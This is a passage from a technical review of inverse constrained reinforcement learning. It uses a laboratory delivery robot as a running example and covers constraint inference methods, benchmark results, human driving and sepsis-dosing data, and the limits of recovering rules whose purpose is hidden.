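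$$\frac{dB}{dt} \geq -\alpha B(s)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The robot may therefore use up its margin, but more and more slowly as the margin shrinks. A safety filter, like those on the furniture-carrying robots, can enforce this condition.

The distance to the tree doesn't work as a barrier function for the car. With $\alpha = 1$, a car 30 metres from the tree may approach at up to 30 metres per second, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second passes the test but still crashes, because it takes 40 metres to stop. The margin $x - v^2/10$ works because it includes the braking distance. To train a network to represent this kind of function, a designer needs examples of states inside and outside the tube, and an ideal constraint learner would label them perfectly.

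Yang and Sibai start by running a reference controller that performs the task without accounting for safety. They use the current constraint to label the states it reaches, and train a barrier function on the labels. Then they run the controller with the resulting safety filter, compare where it goes with where the demonstrators went, update the constraint and repeat. A faster version searches a grid of possible actions in the early rounds and trains the barrier function only at the end.

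They tested the faster version on four simulated systems. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or other failure, then the percentage that reached the goal. ROCBF is an earlier method that treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The method in the last column was trained on the same data as the new method, but with true safety labels.

| System | ROCBF | Learned constraint | True labels |
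|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at fixed speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

On the pendulum, the learned constraint correctly marked most of the failure set and also the states that lead to it, as the theorem predicts. The point robot can stop instantly, so its tube should be just the obstacle. The learner marked the obstacle as forbidden, but also areas far from it, because the demonstrations stayed near the middle.

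The quadrotor results are much weaker. Part of the problem was the use of the faster version. Training the barrier function in every round cut failures from 17.1% to 9.3% and took about a quarter longer, but training with true labels still did far better. The tests also suited the method, because the demonstrators were reference controllers with safety filters, and the learner knew both the reference controller and the dynamics. If a demonstrator departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety, the learner will forbid safe states.

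Performance also depended heavily on the threshold score for counting a state as unsafe, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four systems. Yang and Sibai recommend trying a range of values on validation data. This is easy in a simulator, where the designer knows what a failure is. The laboratory robot could also try different thresholds, but it couldn't count how often each one let it disturb the experiment.

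## When do the methods invent rules or miss real ones?

The laboratory robot might infer a false constraint, which is a rule the staff don't follow, or miss a rule they do follow. It can't count these errors, but it can work out where they are likely. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) explains both errors by identifying what all the rules that fit the demonstrations have in common.

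### What a fitting rule must penalise

Yue and colleagues call a cost function feasible if the demonstrator's policy earns the most reward possible within the cost limit. Many cost functions usually qualify, so Yue and colleagues describe them together as the feasible cost set, excluding any that penalise more actions than necessary.

Whether an action needs a cost depends on its reward advantage:

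$$A(s,a) = Q^r(s,a) - V^r(s)$$

Here $Q^r(s,a)$ is the total reward for taking action $a$ once and then doing what the demonstrator would do. $V^r(s)$ is the total for doing what the demonstrator would do from the start. $Q^c$ and $V^c$ are the same totals for cost. A feasible cost function has to satisfy

$$
Q^c(s,a) - V^c(s)\;
\begin{cases}
= 0 & \text{if the demonstrator takes } a \\
> 0 & \text{if the demonstrator avoids } a \text{ and } A(s,a) > 0 \\
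\leq 0 & \text{if the demonstrator avoids } a \text{ and } A(s,a) \leq 0
\end{cases}
$$

An avoided action must carry extra cost if it would have earned more than the demonstrator's choice, and gets none if it would not. If we treat the choice of route to the freezer as a single action, the three routes cover the three cases:

| Route | Do staff use it? | Reward advantage | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
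| Short | No | −4 − (−6) = 2 | More than 0 |
| Middle | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Long | No | −9 − (−6) = −3 | None |

The cost of the short route could be 0.01 or 1,000. With a hard constraint, either one keeps the robot out.

Suppose there is a fourth route, also of length 6, that nobody uses. Yue and colleagues write that an equally good route the demonstrator never takes must break a rule, but their formula gives it no extra cost. The formula seems right, because someone with two equally good routes may take only one out of habit.

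Demonstrations can't reveal a rule that nobody has a reason to break, such as a rule against taking the long route to the freezer. Yue and colleagues saw this in two of the four grids they tested. The learned policies performed nearly as well as the demonstrator, but the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones. Some forbidden cells had no effect on the demonstrator's best route, so more data from the same task would not have helped identify them.

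### When the assumed reward is wrong

The robot calculates the advantage from the reward it thinks the staff pursue, so an error in that reward can make it invent a rule or miss a real one. In the cold corridor example, the short route has an advantage of −1 for staff who mind the cold as much as 3 extra units of walking. A robot that knows only the distances calculates an advantage of 2 and infers a ban that doesn't exist.

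The opposite error makes the robot miss a real rule. Suppose a rule keeps staff off the short route, but the robot's map gives that route a length of 7 instead of 4. The robot calculates that the short route has an advantage of −1, and concludes that staff had no reason to take it anyway.

An error changes the method's conclusion only if it changes the sign of the advantage. If a rule lowers staff's reward by 2 units per trip, an error smaller than 2 won't make the method miss it, but a rule that lowers their reward by only 0.1 is easily missed.

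For a hard constraint, Yue and colleagues prove that the learner's set contains a cost function $\hat c$ close to any truly feasible one $c$:

$$|c - \hat c| \;\leq\; \zeta\, |A - \hat A|, \qquad \zeta \leq \frac{C_{\max}}{A_{\min}}$$

$\hat A$ is the learner's estimate of the advantage, $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of a step, and $A_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest nonzero advantage. If $C_{\max}$ is 1 and $A_{\min}$ is 2, an error of 0.5 in the advantage changes the cost by at most 0.25. If $A_{\min}$ is 0.1, the bound is 5, which is useless because costs can't exceed 1. The proof covers errors in the learner's model of the environment and of the demonstrator but assumes that the reward is exactly right.

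### Putting a number on doubt

Many methods return one constraint and give no indication of how sure they are. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate a probability for each possible constraint $C$ given the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(C \mid D) \propto P(D \mid C)\, P(C)$$

$P(C)$ is how plausible the rule was before the learner saw any demonstrations. The method can use partial trajectories and suboptimal demonstrations. In the reported results, it inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer policies.

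Suppose the robot starts with a 10% belief that the short route is forbidden and, independently, a 10% belief that the long route is. It watches ten trips, all by the middle route, and uses Scobee and Sastry's model of how people choose. It is now practically certain that the short route is forbidden, but its belief that the long route is forbidden has risen only to 15%. After 100 trips by the middle route, that belief reaches 93%, because under the model people would take the long route about 5% of the time if it were allowed. The extra 90 trips would make no difference to Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold.

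The 93% depends heavily on how careless we assume the staff are. Doubling $\beta$, which sets how reliably people pick the best option, lowers the robot's belief after the same 100 trips to 12%. With perfectly careful staff it would stay at 10%, since the feasible cost set gives no reason to penalise the long route.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to neural networks with VICRL, which estimates a distribution over constraints. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that such methods use only the average constraint, which may be looser than the true one. Their method lets the user choose a confidence level $\lambda$ and searches for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability $\lambda$.

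The method treats a trajectory's safety score as the share of people who would judge the trajectory safe. A network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and produces a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. The method then takes a cautious estimate from this distribution, the value that the true score exceeds with probability $\lambda$. If the network finds the equivalent of four demonstrations in favour of a trajectory and none against, the estimate is 0.87 at $\lambda = 0.5$ but 0.63 at $\lambda = 0.9$. With 40 in favour, the estimate at $\lambda = 0.9$ rises to 0.95, so more favourable evidence loosens the constraint.

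The user can also use this to decide whether to collect more demonstrations. The user sets a confidence level and a minimum reward, and the program learns a constraint and trains a policy. If the policy earns too little, the user collects more demonstrations and tries again. If a very cautious robot had learned only from freezer trips, it would avoid every unfamiliar floor and fail to reach the microscope, which would be a reason to ask for demonstrations of other trips. However, if no policy can earn the minimum reward without breaking the true rule, more demonstrations won't help.

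Subramanian and colleagues ran each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, violation rates fell below 30% on four of five simulated robots, all except the inverted pendulum. On a simulated walking robot, they set the confidence to 80% and tried 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations. Violation rates eventually fell below 20% with all three, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence in steps from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

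These results show that changing the setting changes how cautious the policy is. They are weaker evidence that a stated level such as 80% is accurate, because the violation rate depends on where the policy goes as well as on whether the constraint is strict enough. A robot with no reason to approach a boundary can have a low violation rate even if the learned boundary is in the wrong place.

### Bad luck and missing data

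A robot can also break a rule it has inferred correctly, for example if a trolley skids into the corridor. More demonstrations would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the rule but wouldn't stop the trolley from skidding. Xu and Liu (2024) handle these two problems separately in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

Some methods deal with randomness by estimating the whole distribution of costs and limiting the average over the worst cases. Suppose a robot skids on 5 out of 100 trips when its route passes close to the corridor's entrance, and each skid has a cost of 1. The average cost is 0.05, which meets a limit of 0.1. The average over the worst quarter of trips is 5/25 = 0.2, which exceeds the limit, so the robot has to keep farther from the entrance.

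To deal with missing data, one method trains several randomly thinned versions of the constraint network and measures how much the versions disagree. It also trains the network on extra trajectories that a second program generates to resemble those of the demonstrators and the learner.

Xu and Liu tested the combined method, UAICRL, on three small grids where one move in a hundred was random. The table gives the reward earned before any violation, then the share of runs with a violation. ICRL is Anwar and colleagues' method, and the classifier is the simple baseline described earlier.

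| Method | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.45 / 33% | 0.72 / 19% | 0.13 / 58% |
| ICRL | 0.24 / 53% | 0.53 / 33% | 0.03 / 63% |
| VICRL | 0.54 / 35% | 0.31 / 33% | 0.05 / 45% |
| UAICRL | 0.65 / 13% | 0.68 / 9% | 0.36 / 34% |

UAICRL was the safest method on every grid, but it still broke the rule in about one in three runs on the third grid. Its map of one grid contained fewer false constraints than ICRL's, and Xu and Liu credit the generated trajectories for this. Limiting the worst cases sometimes made the robots too cautious. On a simulated motorway, the GAIL version of constraint learning had the fewest violations of any method but drove too cautiously to earn much reward.

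Generated trips can fill gaps between recorded ones, but they contain no new information about the staff. If the staff have never had a reason to use the long route, a program that imitates their recorded trips can't show whether they would use it if they had one.

### Asking for the right trip

The feasible cost set can help identify which demonstration to request, namely one where breaking the suspected rule would be an advantage. To find out whether the long route is allowed, the robot should ask for a delivery on which that route would be the shortest. If staff use it, it is allowed, and if they take a detour, there is probably a reason to avoid it.

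Qiu and colleagues apply this idea to obstacles in continuous space. Their program starts from a few demonstrations and repeats these steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process, which gives both an estimate of the constraint and its uncertainty at each point.
2. Draw several plausible constraints from the model.
3. On the boundary of each, find the point where the model is least certain.
4. Choose a start and a goal on opposite sides of that point, so that a short path between them should press against the boundary there.
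5. Obtain the demonstration and add it to the data.

The best direction for the start and goal depends on whether the boundary bulges outwards or inwards at that point. Since this is unknown, the program tries both options.

The baseline chose starts and goals at random. The table gives the share of sampled points that each method wrongly marked as safe or unsafe:

| Simulated system | Random trips | Chosen trips |
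|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 1 | 2.12% | 0.04% |
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 2 | 0.88% | 0.00% |
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 3 | 5.08% | 0.44% |
| Quadcopter | 5.77% | 0.81% |

Choosing the trips removed most of the errors, which for the wheeled robot were mainly near the edges of the obstacles. Qiu and colleagues also report fewer errors for a robot arm with seven joints, both in simulation and on hardware, but they give no error rates because a seven-dimensional space is difficult to sample. The percentages also combine two very different mistakes, so 0.81% could be a thin strip of safe space marked as forbidden or a thin strip of obstacle marked as safe.

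The simulated demonstrators would start from any point the program selected. Half of the selections required an estimated chance of at least 55% that the starting point was safe, and the other half required only 30%. A technician asked to start a trip beside the experiment would presumably refuse, but the method has no way to use the information in that refusal.

### When demonstrators break the rule

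A single violation makes a hard-constraint learner, such as Scobee and Sastry's method, reject the rule. A Bayesian learner using Subramanian and colleagues' hard-constraint likelihood would also reject it, however high the rule's prior probability. There would then need to be another explanation for why staff who may use the corridor did so only once.

Recording more trips helps the robot avoid inferring false constraints, but it also makes the robot more likely to miss a real one, because the data is more likely to include a violation. If staff break the rule on one trip in 1,000, the chance of recording at least one violation is about 10% in 100 trips and 63% in 1,000.

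A network whose scores never quite reach 0 is less fragile, but it can still effectively ban the short route. If one trip in 1,000 used the corridor, the short route's score under the likelihood used by Anwar and colleagues would be about 0.0001 times the middle route's.

Soft constraints explicitly allow violations. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* argues that hard constraints are inadequate in random environments, where an agent can rarely reduce the chance of a violation to zero.

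Its method keeps a growing collection $\Pi$ of policies and alternates between two steps, with $J(\pi, f)$ as the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$ and $\epsilon$ as a fixed limit:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{policy:} \quad & \max_{\pi}\; J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \leq \epsilon, \quad \text{then add } \pi \text{ to } \Pi \\
\text{constraint:} \quad & \max_{c}\; \min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; J(\pi, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_E, c) \leq \epsilon
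\end{aligned}
$$

The second step maximizes the cost of the learner's past policies while keeping the cost of the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ within the limit. Suppose staff use the corridor on 2% of trips and the limit is 0.1. The robot's first policy uses the corridor every time, so the program raises the corridor's cost until the staff's average cost reaches the limit, at 0.1/0.02 = 5. The next policy can use the corridor on at most 0.1/5 = 2% of trips, the same as the staff.

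The method therefore copies the staff's 2% violation rate, even if those violations were mistakes. The robot will choose to violate the constraint that often because using its full allowance earns more reward.

The paper proves that the alternation ends at the demonstrator's behaviour if no other policy earns the same reward. It ends there because the method eventually forbids all other behaviour, so the proof doesn't rule out false constraints. The practical version replaces the minimum with an average over past policies, which is easier to compute but loses the guarantee. It also gives less weight to past trajectories that resemble the demonstrator's, since otherwise it would both raise and lower the cost of the same behaviour.

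Bad demonstrations become useful evidence if someone can identify them. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask a person to sort demonstrations into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and to indicate how far apart the groups are, which ordinary rankings don't show. The gaps help the learner tell a minor violation from a serious one. In one test, for example, a simulated agent had to avoid two regions with true penalties of 10 and 100. The method doesn't need to train a new policy for every rule it considers, and Papadimitriou and Brown report more accurate results than earlier constraint inference methods.

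*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) requires less sorting of trajectories. The method takes a small set marked as unsafe and a large unmarked set that may contain violations of any severity. The trajectories in both sets must do the task well. A network learns to assign more cost to the marked trajectories than to the unmarked ones. The policy then imitates the unmarked set while avoiding actions that lead to high cost. The learner doesn't need to know the reward, because the method doesn't use forgone reward as evidence.

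Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with hazards to avoid. It was about as safe as a method trained with the true rewards and costs, and they report that it outperformed the best competing method by nearly 2.8 times. When they reduced the number of marked trajectories on one task from 50 to 5, results gradually got worse but remained better than the competitors'. The laboratory robot could use this method only after several trips had disturbed the experiment and somebody had identified them.

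### Which mistake costs more?

Inventing a constraint wastes opportunities, but missing a real one may do harm. In the laboratory, avoiding the corridor adds 2 units of distance to each freezer trip. If ruining the experiment is as bad as 1,000 extra units, the robot should use the corridor on a single trip only if the chance of a real rule is at most 2/1,000, which means being at least 99.8% sure that the corridor is allowed. The highest confidence level that Subramanian and colleagues tested was 90%.

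This is a reason to accept many false constraints, but their drawbacks add up. About one in eight of the cells banned in Shah and colleagues' clustering study were actually allowed, and a robot with enough bans like these may find no route. An unnecessary ban can also do more harm than a ruined experiment, for example if it closes the corridor when that is the only way to reach someone who needs a first-aid kit.

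The balance also depends on how many trips the robot makes. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that the corridor is off limits, and the experiment can be ruined only once. On one trip, the expected harm from using the corridor is 50 units and the penalty for the detour is 2. Over 1,000 trips, the expected harm is still at most 50, but the detour penalties add up to 2,000. Asking a technician would carry a smaller penalty than either option, provided the technician knows the answer.

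## How have the methods been tested, and do they work on human data?

Researchers usually test a method on a rule they chose themselves, because they can't count false and missed constraints without knowing the true rule. They train a program to obey the rule, then check whether the method can recover it from the program's behaviour. Liu and colleagues built the field's first common benchmark this way in 2022. They point out that nobody knows the exact constraints human drivers follow, so constraints inferred from recordings of real driving can't be checked against the true ones.

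### A benchmark with planted rules

The benchmark has five simulated robots and two driving tasks. HalfCheetah and Ant keep the position limit from Anwar and colleagues' tests, and Walker, a two-legged robot, has the same limit. Swimmer moves forwards more easily than backwards and must not pass position 0.5. The fifth robot, a cart that balances a pole, earns 1 point for each time step it spends left of −0.01 and 0.1 for each one right of 0, but it must not go left of −0.015. The best place to balance is therefore a strip 0.005 units wide.

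The driving tasks use HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, which Liu and colleagues cut into 3,041 scenarios. The learner controls one car and has to reach its destination without crashing, leaving the road or running out of time. The other cars follow their recorded paths. One task limits the learner's speed to 40 metres per second, and the other requires it to stay at least 20 metres from other cars.

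The traffic in these tasks comes from people, but the demonstrations come from trained programs. For all seven tasks, Liu and colleagues trained a program that knew the true rule, ran it, and kept only the runs that didn't violate the rule. In the driving environment, the agent therefore infers a limit that the researchers chose. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues nevertheless describes this environment as a way to investigate whether an agent can infer the constraints that human drivers obey.

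The limits don't closely resemble human ones either. At the recordings' average speed of about 30 metres per second, a two-second gap would be 60 metres. When Liu and colleagues tried that limit, even a program that knew the rule kept driving off the road to maintain its distance. They settled on 20 metres, which is a gap of two thirds of a second at that speed.

They compared four methods: the simple classifier, the GAIL version of constraint learning, the ICRL method of Anwar and colleagues, and their own method, VICRL. Where ICRL gives each action a single score, VICRL gives it a probability distribution over scores:

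$$\phi(s,a) \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$$

A network outputs the two positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each state and action. The average score is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and larger numbers mean more certainty. With $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 2$, for example, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.12. With 0.8 and 0.2, the average is still 0.8, but the standard deviation is 0.28. Training maximises

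$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid \phi)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(\phi \mid D)\,\|\,p(\phi)\right)$$

where $D$ is the demonstrations, $q$ is the network's distribution over scores and $p(\phi)$ is the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. The first term is the likelihood that ICRL uses. The second keeps the scores close to the prior, which discourages the network from banning a lot or becoming very certain on little evidence. The policy then has to satisfy constraints sampled from the distribution, which makes it more cautious where the network is unsure.

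The table gives the average feasible reward, then the share of runs with a violation. Each figure comes from 100 runs.

| Task | Classifier | GAIL version | ICRL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 870 / 47% | 3,480 / 0% | 3,020 / 40% | 3,810 / 0% |
| Ant | 12,000 / 0% | 7,210 / 0% | 8,550 / 0% | 13,700 / 2% |
| Pendulum | 5.7 / 58% | 0.9 / 100% | 1.0 / 73% | 6.6 / 39% |
| Walker | 49 / 0% | 28 / 0% | 127 / 19% | 93 / 7% |
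| Swimmer | 141 / 84% | 578 / 42% | 64 / 88% | 191 / 59% |
| Driving, speed | −0.3 / 33% | −19.3 / 14% | 1.0 / 31% | −0.9 / 24% |
| Driving, distance | 3.8 / 33% | −17.0 / 19% | 2.2 / 41% | 4.6 / 31% |

VICRL earned the most reward on four of the seven tasks, but no method was consistently best. The GAIL version had the fewest violations on both driving tasks, partly because its car left the road much more often than the other methods' cars did. When Liu and colleagues imposed the speed and distance rules together, violation rates hardly changed but rewards fell sharply.

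These results are modest, and the rules are easy. Each rule is a simple limit on one quantity, although the learner has to work out which of its inputs matters, and the driving tasks have 76 inputs.

### What the two scores miss

Feasible reward and violation rate both measure the policy, so they reflect the inferred rule only where the policy goes. Suppose three delivery robots have learned from the freezer trips. The first has banned a single cell of the corridor, the second has banned the whole corridor, and the third has banned all floor except the middle route. All three take the middle route to the freezer, so they all get a perfect score. But on other trips, the first might disturb the experiment, and the third couldn't reach the microscope.

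A correct rule can also score badly. Liu and colleagues warn that training a policy with a Lagrange multiplier doesn't guarantee that it will obey its constraint. A violation rate of 31% could therefore mean that the learner inferred the wrong rule, or that it inferred the right one but its driving policy doesn't follow it.

In the benchmark, Liu and colleagues also ran the four methods on four 7-by-7 grids, where they could draw the inferred rule next to the true one. The classifier, ICRL and VICRL learned policies that closely matched the demonstrator's, but their maps of forbidden cells differed a lot from the true maps, usually marking too many cells as forbidden. ICRL and VICRL both include a term that favours rules that forbid less, but it didn't help much.

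Some studies score the inferred rule directly, as Scobee and Sastry did with their grid, Kim and colleagues with their maze, and Qiu and colleagues with their obstacles. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* reports the mean squared error between the inferred and true constraints over evenly spaced points. On a version of HalfCheetah, its method had an error of 0.05, compared with 0.35 for ICRL. But ICRL's policy matched the places the demonstrator visited slightly better, though this varied widely between seeds.

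On Ant, ICRL's error was 0.41. A learner that allowed everything would have had an error of about 0.40, because the test covered positions from −5 to 5 and the rule banned everything below −1. This result may be unfair to ICRL because, according to the paper, the method might need more tuning for each task.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, say that earlier neural methods had mostly recovered limits on a single variable, such as $x \geq -3$, so they tested curved obstacles. Their method treats demonstrated states as allowed and all others as unlabelled. It then runs a policy that earns more reward than the demonstrator, picks out the states farthest from any demonstration, and trains a classifier to label them forbidden.

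Peng and Billard measured the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions (1 is a perfect match) and the share of steps on which the policy broke the true rule. In the table, "modulation" means steering a simple planned movement around the inferred region, which needs no reinforcement learning.

| Rule and method | Overlap | Steps breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits, ICRL | 0.77 | 28.1% |
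| Speed limits, new method | 0.87 | 3.5% |
| Obstacles in 3D, new method | 0.46 | 0.47% |
| Obstacles in 3D, new method with modulation | 0.42 | 0.15% |

The 3D obstacle test produced the safest policies but the least accurate rules. With reinforcement learning, the new method's rule covered about 94% of the forbidden space, but only about 48% of the space it banned was actually forbidden. Judged by violation rate alone, the method would seem to have learned the obstacles almost perfectly. These demonstrations also came from programs that had access to the true rule.

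### Human drivers

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* also uses HighD but, unlike the benchmark, takes the recorded drivers themselves as the demonstrators. The learner was given about 100 of their trajectories and a reward for reaching the end of the road without a collision. The aim was to find how much distance drivers keep from the car in front at each speed.

At 20 metres per second, the learned limit was about 60 to 80 metres, measured between the centres of the two cars. At 40 metres per second, it was 125 to 150 metres with the new method and 160 to 180 with ICRL and the GAIL version. For all three methods, these distances correspond to a gap of roughly 3 to 4.5 seconds.

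The gap grows with speed and three methods roughly agree, which is encouraging. Common sense can also catch the worst mistakes, such as penalising very large gaps, which no sensible driver would forbid. ICRL and the GAIL version both penalised some of these gaps. The new method didn't, and it also penalised fewer of the situations that drivers had been in.

But common sense isn't enough to judge whether 3 to 4 seconds is right. It is well over the usual recommendation of two seconds cited by Liu and colleagues. The drivers may have been more careful than that, or the learner may have banned shorter gaps that drivers would accept. Light traffic could cause the second problem, because a driver with an empty road ahead keeps a large gap without following any rule.

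The paper also used about 1,000 recorded lane changes from a similar dataset, ExiD, choosing ones with no other vehicle in the way. Its method learned that a car far from its target lane shouldn't move sideways away from it. That is true, but the constraint isn't needed to explain the drivers' behaviour, because a driver who wants to be in the left lane has no reason to drift right.

Other driving studies rely more on what is typical. *How To Not Drive* (2021) adapts Scobee and Sastry's search to traffic by training a model to estimate how similar each step is to the expert's. *DRIVE* (2025) learns a cost for each change of state by making the expert's changes as likely as possible. That cost doesn't depend on how much reward the expert gave up, so the method would treat a common habit much like a safety rule.

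### Doses in intensive care

Medicine is a harder test, because patients react differently to the same dose and researchers can't let a learner experiment on them. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) uses records of sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays. For each four-hour period, the records give 48 patient measurements, the amount of intravenous fluid given and the highest dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

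The goal was to prevent the alarming doses that ordinary reinforcement learning recommends. An earlier algorithm, DDPG, recommended more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for physicians. It also changed the dose by more than that amount between periods 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% for physicians.

Fang and colleagues' constraint network takes a patient's history as input along with the current measurements, because physicians treat patients with the same readings differently depending on their history. To get examples of violations, they trained a second model on the same records and used it to generate treatments that would earn more reward than the physicians' own. The constraint network learned to assign low costs to the real treatments and high costs to the generated ones. This method again infers constraints from forgone reward,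 and it assumes that physicians already do as well as their rules allow. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true.

The learned cost rises when organ failure scores or lactate levels rise, or when blood pressure or heart rate leaves the safe range. It doesn't give doctors a dose limit they could read. A policy trained with this cost never recommended a vasopressor dose above 0.11. This rules out the alarming doses, but physicians sometimes gave more than 0.75, and some of those patients may have needed it.

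The low doses are also weak evidence of what rule the network learned. For comparison, Fang and colleagues wrote a simple rule by hand that penalised only vasopressor doses above 1 and more than 2,000 millilitres of fluid in four hours. The policy trained with that rule recommended vasopressor doses of at most 0.0011. Since a policy trained with a limit of 1 can recommend doses that low, a top dose of 0.11 doesn't show where the learned limit is.

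Fang and colleagues had no true rule to compare against, so they relied on indirect checks. Patients with higher learned costs died more often, which they take as a sign that the cost reflects the quality of treatment. But sicker patients also tend to have higher costs, and very ill patients die more often even when their treatment is good.

Another check ranked equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died by how closely the policy's dose matched the physician's. If the policy is good, survivors should make up more of the closer-matching half than the 50% expected from a policy unrelated to survival.

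| Policy | Survivors in the closer half |
|---|---|
| DDPG | 51.2% |
| New policy, no constraint | 58.9% |
| New policy, handwritten rule | 57.8% |
| New policy, learned constraint | 60.0% |

Fang and colleagues report an 8.85 percentage point improvement over DDPG. Most of it comes from using a better kind of policy, which is already 7.75 points ahead without any constraint. The learned constraint adds 1.1 points, less than the variation between random seeds. The measure may also favour low doses, because patients who got little vasopressor were presumably less ill and more likely to survive.

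Standard statistical methods give conflicting estimates of how well the policy would perform. Among ten policies, including one that chose doses at random, it ranked first by weighted importance sampling and last by the doubly robust estimator. These results are weak support for using the policy on patients, and they give almost no information about whether the network found a rule that physicians follow.

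### Human movement and newer robot tests

Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2018), in *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, fitted an objective and constraints together to a person's movements. With constraints on shoulder movement, their model predicted individual movements with low error. This suggests that the model is useful, but it doesn't show why the shoulder stopped where it did. The person might have been unable to move it farther, or might have found doing so uncomfortable. In this case, at least, someone could check independently by measuring how far the shoulder can move.

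In other tests, people gave the demonstrations but researchers supplied the rule, such as Scobee and Sastry's test with walking volunteers and Papadopoulos and Vouros's with keyboard control. These tests show how well methods work when demonstrators are clumsy and inconsistent, and researchers can check the results against the rule they supplied. But the tests don't show whether a method can find a rule that demonstrators follow without being given it.

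Other recent work tests whether learned constraints work on real hardware. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints in temporal logic, which can express requirements about the order of events. Using these constraints, a real robot arm inserted a peg into shallow holes tilted at angles it hadn't seen before and kept stable contact throughout. The arm needed up to four hours of practice for each experiment. This suggests that the constraints can transfer between tasks, but a successful insertion doesn't prove that the demonstrator followed the same constraints.

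The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues still calls driving, robotics and healthcare "potential applications", which seems fair. In simulation, the methods can often recover a planted rule well enough to guide a policy, even if the recovered rule is too broad. The evidence that they can recover rules people follow unprompted is much weaker, mostly because the true rules in those tests were unknown. A more convincing test would take a written rule that people already follow, such as a hospital's dosing protocol, withhold it from the method, and check whether the method can recover it from the records.

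## Can a learner recover a requirement whose purpose it cannot see?

The robot inferred the corridor rule from route lengths and the staff's choices. Its calculation only compares the reward the staff earned with the reward they turned down, so the result would be the same whether they avoided the corridor because of vibration or superstition. Not knowing the purpose of a requirement therefore does not in itself stop a learner from recovering it. The simulated position limits support this, since nothing bad happens to HalfCheetah behind position −3 and some methods still recovered a limit close to it.

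The robot can recover a rule whose purpose it cannot see if breaking the rule would have helped the demonstrator and the robot's variables can express the rule. It finds "Never enter the corridor" because the corridor saves 2 units and the robot's variables include its position. It misses a rule with the same hidden purpose, which protects another experiment beside the long route, because nobody in a hurry would go that way anyway.

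Such a miss is harder to repair when the requirement's purpose is hidden. If the long route crossed a wet floor, a designer looking at the building might add the missing rule by hand. If the problem is vibration, nothing in the recordings or the robot's sensor data gives the designer a reason to look.

### Rules that depend on something hidden

The experiment may not run every day. Suppose it runs on 60% of days, and the staff, who know which days those are, use the corridor on the other 40%. The robot can't tell the days apart. What it does next depends on how it learns and which days it watched:

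| How the robot learns | What it then does | Trips that shake the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, watching only days when the experiment runs | Never uses the corridor | 0% |
| Hard constraint, watching both kinds of day | Always uses the corridor | 60% |
| Soft constraint, watching both kinds of day | Uses the corridor on 40% of trips, chosen blindly | 24% |
| Copying, watching both kinds of day | Uses the corridor on 40% of trips, chosen blindly | 24% |

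A complete ban on using the corridor is safe but too broad, since it wastes 2 units per trip on idle days. A hard-constraint learner drops the ban as soon as one demonstration shows a technician walking through. The robots that shake the experiment on 24% of trips would look perfect in a test that only compared routes, because they use the corridor exactly as often as the staff do.

More data won't fix this. The staff average 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 units per trip and never disturb the experiment. A robot that can't tell whether the experiment is running has to accept either an average of 6 or some ruined experiments. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) studies imitation when the expert and the learner sense different things. It gives a criterion for determining, from a diagram of what affects what, whether the demonstrations are enough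 to imitate the expert. They aren't enough in the laboratory, because the experiment affects both the route the staff choose and the harm that route does, and the robot observes nothing that indicates whether the experiment is running.

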